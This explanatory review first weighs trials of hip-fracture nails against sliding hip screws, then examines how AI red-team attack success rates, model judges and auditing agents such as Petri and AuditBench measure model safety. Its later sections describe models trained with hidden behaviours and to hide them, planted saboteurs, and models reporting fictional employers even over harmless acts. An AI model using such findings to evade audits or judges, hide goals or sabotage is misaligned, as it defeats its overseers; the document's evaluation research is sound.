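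The most serious complication was a new break in the thigh bone, either during the operation or months later, often at the tip of the nail. *Dual lag screw cephalomedullary nail versus the classic sliding hip screw* (Kouvidis, Sakellariou and colleagues, 2012) cites an estimate of 18.7 such fractures a year per 1,000 patients with the standard Gamma nail, compared with 4.4 with the sliding hip screw. The paper suggests that the early nails' shape may have been partly to blame. These nails were 17 millimetres thick at the top and bent by 10 degrees, and surgeons had to drill the hollow of the bone 2 millimetres wider than the nail.

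### Redesigned nails and out-of-date trials

Manufacturers made later nails thinner and straighter. Bhandari and colleagues pooled 25 trials published between 1991 and 2005 and found that nails multiplied the risk of a broken thigh bone by 4.5. The increase was no longer statistically significant in the trials from 2000 onwards, and they concluded that better designs and more practice had solved the problem. Georgiannos, Lampridis and Bisbinas (*Complications following Treatment of Trochanteric Fractures with the Gamma3 Nail*, 2014) found fewer broken thigh bones and reoperations in 175 patients with a redesigned Gamma nail than in 192 earlier patients with its predecessor. But the difference may be due to the surgeons having become better at nailing.

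Lewis and colleagues tested the claim on a larger set of trials by dividing them according to when they were published. These are their figures for thigh bones that broke after the operation. (The extra fractures per 1,000 are calculated from the raw counts.)

| Trials published | With nails | With plates | Extra fractures per 1,000 patients with nails | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
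| Before 2010 | 39 of 2,047 | 2 of 2,012 | 18 | 4.43 (2.12 to 9.26) |
| From 2010 | 21 of 1,481 | 5 of 1,481 | 11 | 2.77 (1.18 to 6.51) |

The newer trials still show a higher risk with nails, which counts against the view that redesign had solved the problem. But the figures are too uncertain to support the conclusion of Lewis and colleagues that newer designs have not reduced the risk. The best estimate fell, and chance could easily explain the fall (p = 0.42), but so could a real improvement. Publication dates are also a poor guide to design. The trial by Kouvidis and colleagues counts as newer because it was published in 2012, but its patients had their operations in 2005 and 2006.

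Old trials can therefore make a device look worse than its current version is. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Internal fixation treatments for intertrochanteric fracture*, pooled trials of the Gamma nail as if it were a single implant and found higher odds of reoperation than with the sliding hip screw (odds ratio 1.61, interval 1.02 to 2.53). A surgeon could fairly object that some of those nails are no longer sold. But as long as manufacturers keep changing the nail, surgeons can make that objection to every unfavourable trial. The same problem arises with new versions of AI models.

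A register can help here because it records the implants surgeons are using now. Matre and colleagues studied 7,643 Norwegian operations for simple fractures between 2005 and 2010, including only recent nail designs. Within a year, 4.2% of patients with nails needed another operation, compared with 2.4% of those with sliding hip screws. After three years the figures were 7.1% and 4.5%.

The implants were not assigned at random, but the choice usually followed hospital policy rather than a surgeon's view of the patient, and the two groups were similar in age and general health. Differences between the patients therefore probably don't fully explain the result. The nails had one advantage. A year after surgery, 32% of patients with nails reported no problems walking, compared with 24% of the others, though many patients did not return the questionnaire and the difference had disappeared by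 three years.

The later evidence on reoperations is mixed. *Extramedullary versus intramedullary fixation of stable trochanteric femoral fractures*, a meta-analysis limited to simple fractures and modern devices, found no difference in complications or function, though operations were shorter and blood loss was lower with nails. It is therefore uncertain whether modern nails cause more harm than sliding hip screws in simple fractures, and there is little sign that they have greater lasting benefits.

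### Stronger in the laboratory

Kouvidis and colleagues tested a nail that holds the ball of the hip with two screws instead of one. In laboratory tests, it had held significantly better than a sliding hip screw under repeated loads from several directions. Surgeons hoped the better grip would stop the screws from cutting out through the ball, a common way for fixation to fail.

Among 165 randomised patients, the screw cut out in 5 of the 79 treated with sliding hip screws and 3 of the 86 treated with nails. Six patients with sliding hip screws and seven with nails needed another operation, and average function scores after a year were almost identical, at 74.7 and 74.3. In three patients with nails, one of the two screws backed out of the bone, a type of failure that the second screw had introduced.

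The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from the extra strength, and the difference in cut-outs was in the direction the laboratory tests predicted. But most sliding hip screws were already strong enough. Even a nail that never cut out would have prevented failure in only about 6% of these patients, and any new problem it caused would reduce that benefit.

### The 2022 Cochrane review

Lewis and colleagues' review compares nails with plates, mostly sliding hip screws. It covers 76 studies with 10,979 participants, more than the Cochrane review of screws and plates for fractures inside the hip capsule. A risk ratio below 1 favours nails, except for walking, where a ratio above 1 favours them.

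| Outcome | Studies | Participants | Risk ratio, nails against plates (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within four months | 30 | 4,603 | 0.96 (0.79 to 1.18) | Moderate |
| Death at 12 months | 47 | 7,618 | 0.99 (0.90 to 1.08) | Moderate |
| Further surgery | 50 | 8,398 | 1.15 (0.89 to 1.50) | Low |
| Delirium | 5 | 1,310 | 1.22 (0.67 to 2.22) | Low |
| Walking independently within four months | 7 | 719 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.23) | Very low |
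| Superficial infection | 35 | 5,087 | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.96) | Moderate |
| Bone fails to heal | 40 | 4,959 | 0.55 (0.32 to 0.96) | Moderate |
| New fracture during surgery | 35 | 4,872 | 2.94 (1.65 to 5.24) | Moderate |
| New fracture after surgery | 46 | 7,021 | 3.62 (2.07 to 6.33) | Moderate |

The reviewers estimate that nails prevent one superficial infection for every 303 patients and cause one extra fracture for every 67. The effect on further surgery is less clear, even with 8,398 participants, because so few patients need it. If 43 in every 1,000 patients with plates have another operation, the best estimate for nails is 49, with a plausible range of 38 to 64. Only four studies measured how well patients managed daily activities in the first four months, and their results varied too much to combine.

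NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, examined this review and proposed to keep recommending the sliding hip screw for most of these fractures. It mistakenly cited a higher risk of failed healing with nails as one of its reasons, when the review had found a lower risk. The extra fractures with nails still support its choice.

### Replacing an implant that already works

The surgeons who first operated on broken hips could see on the ward that their patients got out of bed much sooner than patients who had no operation. Surgeons who switched to nails could see no such difference, because patients with sliding hip screws also got up within days. About 95% of patients in the Cochrane review needed no further surgery, whichever implant they had, so a surgeon could nail hundreds of hips, watch nearly all of them heal, and still not know whether the older implant would have done better.

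The harms are just as hard to notice. On the Cochrane figures, a surgeon who nails 50 hips a year will see one extra fracture about every 16 months and one fewer infection about every six years. Only a head-to-head comparison with thousands of patients can reliably detect differences of that size. Waiting for such a comparison would have done patients fairly little harm, since anyone who didn't get a nail in 1999 would have had a sliding hip screw, not traction. A nail can cost three to six times as much as a sliding hip screw, according to Rogmark and colleagues.

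### Surgeons' reasons for preferring nails

The best argument for nails is that the sliding hip screw may lack support in some fractures. Jacob and colleagues cite a study of patients with sliding hip screws in which 22% of those with a broken outer wall needed another operation, compared with 3% of those whose wall was intact. In 74% of the patients with a broken wall, the wall had broken during the original operation. A surgeon who chooses a sliding hip screw for a bone that looks sound may therefore end up with an unstable fracture. None of these patients had a nail, so the study can't show that nails would have done better, but this risk is a sensible reason for surgeons to want one.

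Jacob and colleagues also mention smaller cuts, less bleeding and shorter operations. The time saved can be small. In the trial by Kouvidis and colleagues, nailing took 51 minutes on average and fitting a sliding hip screw took 55.

Familiarity also affects what surgeons choose. Ostrum surveyed 316 surgeons about the screws that lock the far end of a long nail, which they have to place freehand, and 41% said they decided whether to use them based on their own comfort with the technique rather than the type of fracture. Choosing this way can be reasonable, because a surgeon who has trained mostly on nails may well get better results with them than with an unfamiliar plate.

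Nails may benefit patients with unstable fractures. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing the Intramedullary Nail and Extramedullary Fixation*, pooled ten trials of these fractures and found no significant difference in deaths. In a combined analysis of five of the trials, patients with nails had better function. That analysis combined p-values, which can indicate that a difference exists but not how large it is.

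In the Cochrane review, 12 trials of unstable fractures gave a risk ratio for further surgery of 0.78, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.61. Nails might therefore reduce repeat operations by more than half or increase them by more than half. Lewis and colleagues want future trials to concentrate on unstable fractures, because the benefits of nails are most likely to outweigh the extra broken bones in those cases.

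## Red-team success rates and the models that judge them

Researchers can compare hip implants by counting deaths and repeat operations. Comparisons of AI systems' safety often use counts of successful attacks, so researchers must first decide how many tries an attacker gets and who judges whether a try has succeeded. These choices can affect the result more than differences between the systems do.

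When red teaming exposes a weakness, a developer needs only one confirmed failure to study it and try to fix it. But researchers increasingly use red teaming to measure systems as well. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers routinely cite attack success rates as evidence that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a fix has worked, or that one attack is stronger than another. They argue that the rates often can't support these conclusions.

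### How researchers compute a success rate

Researchers start with a list of requests that the system should refuse. They apply an attack to each one and decide which of the system's answers do the forbidden thing. The attack success rate is usually the share of requests on which the attack succeeded. An attack that works on 30 of 100 requests therefore has a rate of 30%, whether the attacker tried each request once or hundreds of times.

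Red-team tests often produce far too many answers for people to read. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether 16 models would help with research misconduct and collected 21,600 answers. Three people labelled 1,000 of them, and model judges scored nearly all 21,600.

A model judge receives the request, the answer and a description of what counts as success, and returns a verdict. Some judges are general-purpose models with written instructions, while others are smaller models trained on examples of harmful and harmless answers. The success rate depends heavily on the description. *SciIntBench* counts an answer as compliance if it helps with the misconduct or merely rationalises it. A stricter definition would give a lower rate for the same answers.

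Model judges have spread quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 7 healthcare studies from 2024 that used them, 81 from 2025, and 46 from January and February 2026 alone. The reviewers searched for phrases such as "LLM as a judge", so part of the rise may only reflect growing use of the phrase. In safety research, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes model judges as the de facto standard for large evaluations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that it has also become common to publish their raw verdicts without correcting for errors or giving a confidence interval.

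### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues use an imaginary drug trial to explain the problem. After three years, 65% of patients on a new drug are still alive, compared with 40% of those on the standard treatment. These figures describe the patients in the trial. To conclude that the drug is better, doctors also have to believe that other patients would respond the same way, and that three-year survival is a good enough measure of "better" when the drug may have side effects.

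Suppose the researchers had counted survival after two years for the new drug and after three years for the standard treatment. Recruiting more patients wouldn't make the two figures comparable, because they would still measure survival over different periods.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that two success rates are comparable if they have conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare, and measurement validity means that each rate measures its quantity accurately. A confidence interval can't show whether either condition holds, since it only accounts for chance variation.

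Any doctor would notice if someone compared one treatment's two-year survival with another's three-year survival. The equivalent mistake in red teaming, comparing success rates that are defined differently, is easier to miss. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that papers often defined the success rate ambiguously and that published code often left out the calculation.

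### Counting rules

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of giving in each time someone makes a forbidden request, and that the tries are independent. With one try per request, the success rate is 5%. If the attacker gets 50 tries and needs only one success, the rate is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

So the same attack on the same system has a success rate of 5% or 92%, depending on how researchers count. The 5% is closer to the risk from someone who asks once out of curiosity, and the 92% is closer to the risk from someone determined to get an answer. If one system's rate is 5% and another's is 92%, but the rates were counted in these different ways, they don't show that the first system is safer.

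Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an older model from Meta. The success rates were 89% for the new attack and 31% for its rival. The researchers who ran the comparison had collected 392 answers to each request for the new attack and judged the most promising one, but had judged only a single answer for the rival. If every request had a 1% chance of success per answer, 392 answers would include at least one success 98% of the time. The new attack may still be stronger, but the counting rule could have produced the entire gap.

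Researchers can't calculate the rate of at least one success in many tries from the average rate for a single try alone. They also need results for each request. If every request succeeds 5% of the time, the average is 5%, and 50 tries give a rate of 92%. If one request in 20 always succeeds and the rest never do, the average is also 5%, but 50 tries still give 5%. In experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, the rate for a single try stayed near 20% across most settings of a model, while the rate for at least one success in 49 tries varied much more.

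They also gave Llama 2 a set of supposedly forbidden requests without using any attack. When each request was tried 50 times, 83% succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had compared 17 attacks over about 50 tries each and reported 88% for the best one. The two teams used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either. But they suggest that much of an attack's apparent strength can come from the number of tries, and that researchers should compare it with simply repeating the request without an attack.

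### Requests that a system may answer

A success rate also depends on whether the system should have refused the requests. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, but one is a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions, which doesn't seem to violate any policy.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They thought that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models and presented it as a failure to enforce the company's ban. With these requests, a high rate may mostly show that the models answered questions they were allowed to answer. Even a perfect judge wouldn't solve this problem of construct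 validity.

### The judge's mistakes

Even with sensible requests and the same counting rule, the judge can make two equally safe systems look different. How different depends on its sensitivity to real successes and its specificity on harmless answers. For one try per request:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first part of the sum comes from real successes and the second from false alarms. Here is an invented example in which two systems each receive 1,000 requests.

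| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Real successes flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 45 | 135 |
| Observed success rate | 13.5% | 22.5% |

System B looks two-thirds worse than system A, although they are equally safe. The judge's specificity matters so much because harmless answers outnumber real successes by nine to one. Even if every attack failed, A would score 5% and B 15%.

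A judge can be equally accurate overall on two systems and still distort the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge tends to count failed attacks as successes on one system and miss successful attacks on the other, so the observed rates are 60% and 46%.

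Judges make different mistakes on different systems. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, for a harmful answer, but rarely made this kind of mistake with other models.

False alarms also build up over repeated tries. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent. Over 50 tries, it will flag at least one answer 92% of the time, even if all the answers are harmless. In practice, a judge probably makes similar mistakes on similar answers, so the figure would be lower. But a success rate that requires only one flagged answer in many tries is still much more vulnerable to false alarms than a rate based on a single try.

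### Correcting for the mistakes

If researchers know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.085 ÷ 0.85 for system A and 0.075 ÷ 0.75 for system B, both of which equal 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed using it for model judges.

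To apply the correction, researchers need people to label enough harmful and harmless answers to estimate both error rates. The sample may have to be large. If people label 100 harmless answers from system B and the judge clears 85, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 0.78 to 0.92. With an observed rate of 22.5%, the corrected rate could be from 1% to 18%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly. With 1,000 harmless answers, the range narrows to 7% to 13%.

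The judge also has to be much better than chance. For a judge that guesses, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the formula divides by zero. If they add up to 1.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes ten points in the corrected rate.

Researchers can do less labelling by measuring the judge's errors on one system and applying the result to others. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them. If they used the judge's specificity on system A for system B, the corrected rate for B would be 20.6% instead of 10%, and the apparent gap between the two systems would grow from 9 points to almost 11.

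Fiedler found a much worse case in real data from exam questions with an answer key. On biology questions, one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model separately removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. This judge was barely better than chance on one of the models.

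Another method, PPI++, takes the average of the human labels for each system and adjusts it by how much the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers differ from its verdicts on the labelled ones. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In the biology test, PPI++ put the right model ahead and did better than the alternatives, but its estimate of the lead, 14.9 points, was too high. Deciding whether an answer is harmful is often harder than marking these questions, which had right and wrong answers.

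### Where judges match people

To see how far anyone can trust a judge's verdicts, researchers compare them with people's. A simple percentage of agreement can be misleading. If two judges each call 95% of answers safe and do so at random, they will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

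It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Judge models do well when the question is whether a model refused. In *SciIntBench*, two judges had kappas of 0.857 and 0.868 with the consensus of three people. Pairs of people scored between 0.852 and 0.894, so the judges agreed with the consensus about as well as the people agreed among themselves. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for scientific work. Its judges scored between 0.77 and 0.84 against the majority view of five experts, which was also within the range for pairs of experts. In one of the tasks, the judge checked a proposed law against a list of explicit requirements and could run code to do so.

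Results in healthcare vary more. In the review by Li and colleagues, judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of verdicts across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Agreement was 89% when judges checked individual facts in hospital records, but 73% when they rated mental-health counselling. In another study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. These figures may also somewhat overstate agreement, since researchers who find that a judge disagrees with experts may decide not to use it.

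A model that judges ordinary cases well may judge unusual ones badly. One model in the review had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 after researchers altered them. This drop is worrying for red teaming, where attacks can produce very odd answers.

### Where judges disagree

Judges agree much less about whether an answer is safe than about whether it is a refusal. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess the same answers on six criteria. For English answers about violence, crime and similar subjects, chance-corrected agreement was 0.90 on whether the model had refused and 0.60 on whether the answer was safe. For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, agreement on safety was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

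Part of the reason is that most of the judges labeled nearly all of this advice safe, which leaves little room to do better than chance. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The judges disagreed about what "safe" means, which a larger sample wouldn't settle. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their study can't show which judge was closer to what people think.

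*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most discouraging results. The researchers attacked four models with five methods and used one judge to pick out apparently harmful answers. People then labelled 6,642 of these answers and rated only 1,437 (about 22%) as harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but this reading fits its counts.) The researchers also tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Average accuracy was between 50% and 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

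On one model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's flags that were correct. This correction is cruder than the formula above because it ignores any harmful answers the judge missed.

*SciIntBench* and *A Coin Flip for Safety* seem to contradict each other because they tested different things. *SciIntBench* used recent general-purpose models as judges and had people label a sample from the full range of answers, including many plain refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used four judges from 2024 and tested them only on answers that another judge had already flagged. Removing the easy cases was bound to lower accuracy. Its result therefore doesn't show that judges are right only half the time on all answers, or that newer judges would do equally badly. But a success rate counts the flagged answers,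 so accuracy on those answers is very important.

### Lenient judges and judges of their own work

In red teaming, false alarms make systems look more dangerous than they are, but judges can also miss failures and make systems look safer. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed half of the last message from each of 50 medical conversations and tested whether four models would detect that information was missing. Four judge models and two independent clinicians then rated a sample of 50 answers. The judge models rated between 66% and 84% of the answers as dealing with the gap appropriately, compared with 52% for the stricter clinician.

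The more lenient clinician approved 70% of the answers, and only one judge clearly approved more. The two clinicians agreed on only 74% of the answers. So the judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician, but it is less certain that they were more permissive than clinicians in general. The sample was small, and some of the shortened messages were still answerable. But the gap between the judges and the human consensus was larger on the messages that Afrasyab considered truly incomplete.

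Model judges are sometimes stricter than people. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had three model judges and three senior law students rate legal reasoning about human rights cases. On average, the models gave lower marks than the students for thoroughness. Researchers therefore can't subtract a standard amount from a model judge's scores to make them match people's.

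A judge may also favour models from its own company. When GPT-5.5 judged its own answers in the medical study, it found overconfidence in 14% of them. The other three judges found it in 30%, which moved GPT-5.5 from second to third place among the four models. But GPT-5.5 was generally lenient, and with 50 conversations its extra leniency towards itself could be due to chance. Meguimtsop and colleagues found very little favouritism, with GPT-5.5 counting refusals by OpenAI's models only about one percentage point more often than a Claude judge did. Evaluators can easily avoid the risk by not using a company's model as the only judge of that company's systems.

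Using several judges helps only to a degree, because they can make the same mistakes. In the healthcare review, panels of different models were among the judges that agreed best with experts. But in the medical study, the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 answers that all four judges had approved. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found types of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

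### Using an imperfect judge

An imperfect judge can still show whether a system has improved. Suppose a fix halves the true success rate from 20% to 10%. With a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the measured rate would fall from 30% to 22.5%. Both figures are too high and the improvement looks too small, but the direction is right. This holds whenever the judge is better than chance and its error rates stay the same. A developer can't assume the error rates will stay the same, because a fix may change how the system words its refusals, which may make them easier or harder for the judge to recognise.

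Averages can also be more trustworthy than individual verdicts. Raina and colleagues found that their judges agreed only weakly with the law students and concluded that the judges weren't a valid substitute. Yet the judges' and students' average scores put three ways of instructing the model in the same order, for both thoroughness and conciseness. This is modest evidence, because two random rankings of three items would match one time in six. But it suggests that a judge that is unreliable on single answers might still help to choose between versions of a system.

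The strongest argument for model judges is that they cost less than human labelers. A research team that used human labels for everything would have to test far fewer requests and might miss rare failures. Li and colleagues suggest using model judges for routine assessment and sending uncertain or high-stakes cases to experts. In the invented example, the judge would flag 225 of system B's 1,000 answers, and people who read only those would find 90 of the 100 real successes. They could then read a random sample of the other 775 to estimate how many the judge had missed.

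## AI agents that audit other models

Unlike model judges, auditing agents also set up the situations in which another model, the target, might misbehave. Anthropic's Petri, released as open-source software in October 2025, is a leading example.

### How Petri audits a model

A researcher starts by writing seed instructions, a plain-language description of the situation to test. In one Anthropic study, the instructions called for the target model to work as an AI agent inside a fictional organisation. It would get a routine job, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and come across evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files.

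A language model called the auditor then works out how to stage this. It writes the target's standing instructions, invents tools for it and sends it messages as if from a user. Whenever the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so nothing happens outside the conversation. If the target refuses or the scene isn't working, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

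Afterwards a model judge summarises the transcript and scores it for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other behaviours. Petri runs many of these conversations at once and passes the most worrying transcripts to the researcher, who reads and interprets them. In the wrongdoing study, several models tried to report their fictional employer. Some did so even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

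Rewinding a conversation to an earlier point creates a counting problem like the one in red teaming. If the target remarks that it is probably in a test, and the auditor rewinds and gets a second version without the remark, it isn't obvious whether the conversation should count as one in which the target noticed the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports separate figures for the last version, for any version, and for the average across versions.

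### Use before comparison

Anthropic used earlier forms of these agents to assess its Claude 4 models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it released Petri. It also adapted them to compare its models with OpenAI's, in an exercise in which each company tested the other's. The UK AI Security Institute used a pre-release version of Petri in its testing of Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since then.

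Anthropic uses the results to help decide which models are safe to release and to use internally. Its October 2025 *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* cites the company's audits of new models as evidence that Claude is unlikely to undermine the company's work. Petri was only one part of those audits, so it may never have determined a decision by itself. In August 2026 Anthropic also used Petri to score attempts at fixing alignment failures, but warned that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

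Souly and colleagues at the UK institute built sabotage tests on top of Petri. They had four models, including a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. A model judge flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. The researchers found no sabotage and called this initial evidence in the preview model's favour. They also warned that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of not being caught.

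Anthropic did have some evidence that auditing agents work. In July 2025 it described tests of three agents on models in which researchers had planted a fault. The agent it had built for the Claude 4 assessment found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read many transcripts to confirm them. Another agent, which investigated a single model with a hidden goal, found the goal in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Three of four human teams had found the same goal in an earlier study.

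A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, deliberately poor research and cheating on coding tests. The objection is fair, because the score of 7 out of 10 gives missed sabotage the same weight as missed flattery. None of these tests compared the agent used for Claude 4 with a rival method on the same models.

### The AuditBench trial

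The nearest thing to a head-to-head trial is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026), which released 56 target models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. One of these, flattery, shows up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular settings. For example, a model may slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or give nothing but praise to users who work at Anthropic.

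The researchers made four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, and two learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing a model with that behaviour. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for one model in each pair and a stronger method for the other.

An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each target. It could hold an ordinary conversation with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had an extra tool. At the end of each run it wrote ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if a model judge rated any of them correct. The agent did 16 runs for each target in each configuration, or 896 runs per configuration.

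Three of the extra tools were sampling tools, which get the target to write text outside its usual role as an assistant. Another three did the same through a second model, which wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results at once. Five were interpretability tools, which read or alter the target's internal activity as it processes text. The last gave the agent the 50 most striking transcripts from a Petri audit that used 106 seed instructions to test the target.

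| What the agent had | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and a sampling tool | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and a sampling tool with a helper | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Chat and the worst interpretability tool | 22.3% |

The agent with Petri's transcripts could do everything the plain-chat agent could, but it found fewer behaviours. The comparison was between chat with and without Petri's output, and did not include Petri on its own.

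### How firm the Petri result is

The gap between plain chat and chat with Petri is 4.6 percentage points. If all the runs were independent, its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a figure, would be:

√[(0.355 × 0.645 + 0.309 × 0.691) ÷ 896] ≈ 0.022

So the gap is about 2.1 standard errors, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Many researchers would call that statistically significant.

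The runs were not independent, though. They covered only 14 behaviours, and Petri's effect varied widely among them. The agent found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts and 17 without, a gain of 38 percentage points. It found withholding of information from users who might harm animals in 37 of 64 runs with the transcripts and 60 without, a loss of 36 points. With a slightly different list of behaviours, Petri could easily have come out ahead.

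A better calculation treats each behaviour as a single observation. Sheshadri and colleagues describe Petri's effect in detail for only those two behaviours, but that is enough to set a lower limit on the standard error. If the effect were identical for the other 12, the two large swings would still make the standard error about 3.9 points, and any variation among the 12 would make it larger. The gap is therefore at most 1.2 standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from at least 13 points worse to at least 4 points better.

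AuditBench therefore can't show whether Petri's transcripts help or hinder an investigator looking for hidden behaviours in general. It is better evidence about these 14 behaviours, but the agent seems to have read the same saved transcripts in all 16 runs on a model, so an unlucky batch would have affected all 16.

The best tool beat plain chat by 22.5 points, nearly ten standard errors by the simple calculation. The choice of behaviours is much less likely to explain a gap that large.

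Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's poor performance largely to its default seed instructions. Most of these describe high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, and Petri's developers hadn't designed them to cover every kind of worrying behaviour. The researchers also suggest that Petri can complement plain chat for behaviours that emerge over several turns of conversation. Several of them helped build Petri, so they might be inclined to excuse it, but they did publish an unflattering number about it.

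### The best tool depends on how the target was trained

With the winning tool, a helper model wrote the openings of texts and the target continued them. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confessing and 82.6% after the stronger. Since its overall rate was 58.0%, it must have averaged about 31% on models that had learned from conversations.

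Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool suits how the first group of models was trained. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own bad behaviour may well write more of the same when asked to continue a document. If so, part of the tool's success comes from recovering the training material. An auditor of a commercial model can't count on finding such material, since nobody is likely to have trained the model on 40,000 descriptions of its flaw.

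Results with the interpretability tools also varied with the strength of the training against confessing. On document-trained models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% after the weaker training, but did 3.5 percentage points worse than plain chat after the stronger training.

The agent did worst on targets that had learned from conversations and then had the stronger training, finding the behaviour in 22.2% of runs averaged over all configurations. Nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. With 224 runs per configuration in this group, the standard error of the difference between two configurations is about 4 points even if the runs are independent, so there is no good evidence that any tool helped.

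A single ranking of tools therefore depends on the mix of target models. If all 56 models had been trained on conversations, the winning tool's overall figure would have been closer to 31% than 58%. Nobody knows which kind of training produces faults most like those of future commercial models, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

### Good tools in an agent's hands

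Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent. They applied each one to a target and asked a model judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test were little help to the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

When the agent had the basic text-continuation tool, it never called it in two-thirds of runs. With this version, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on document-trained behaviours that the helper version reliably exposed. The helper seems to have done work that the agent could have done itself.

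Petri's transcripts caused a different problem. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with plain chat. The agents with summaries had received many leads about sabotage, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself, which wasn't one of the planted behaviours.

Agents could fail even when they had good evidence. One target became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy and failed to name the behaviour.

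These failures come from the investigator as much as from the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Their investigator also differs from the system Anthropic uses for its own audits, in which a person reads Petri's transcripts.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested something much closer to that system. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two without that training. An in-house version of Petri examined all five, using about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

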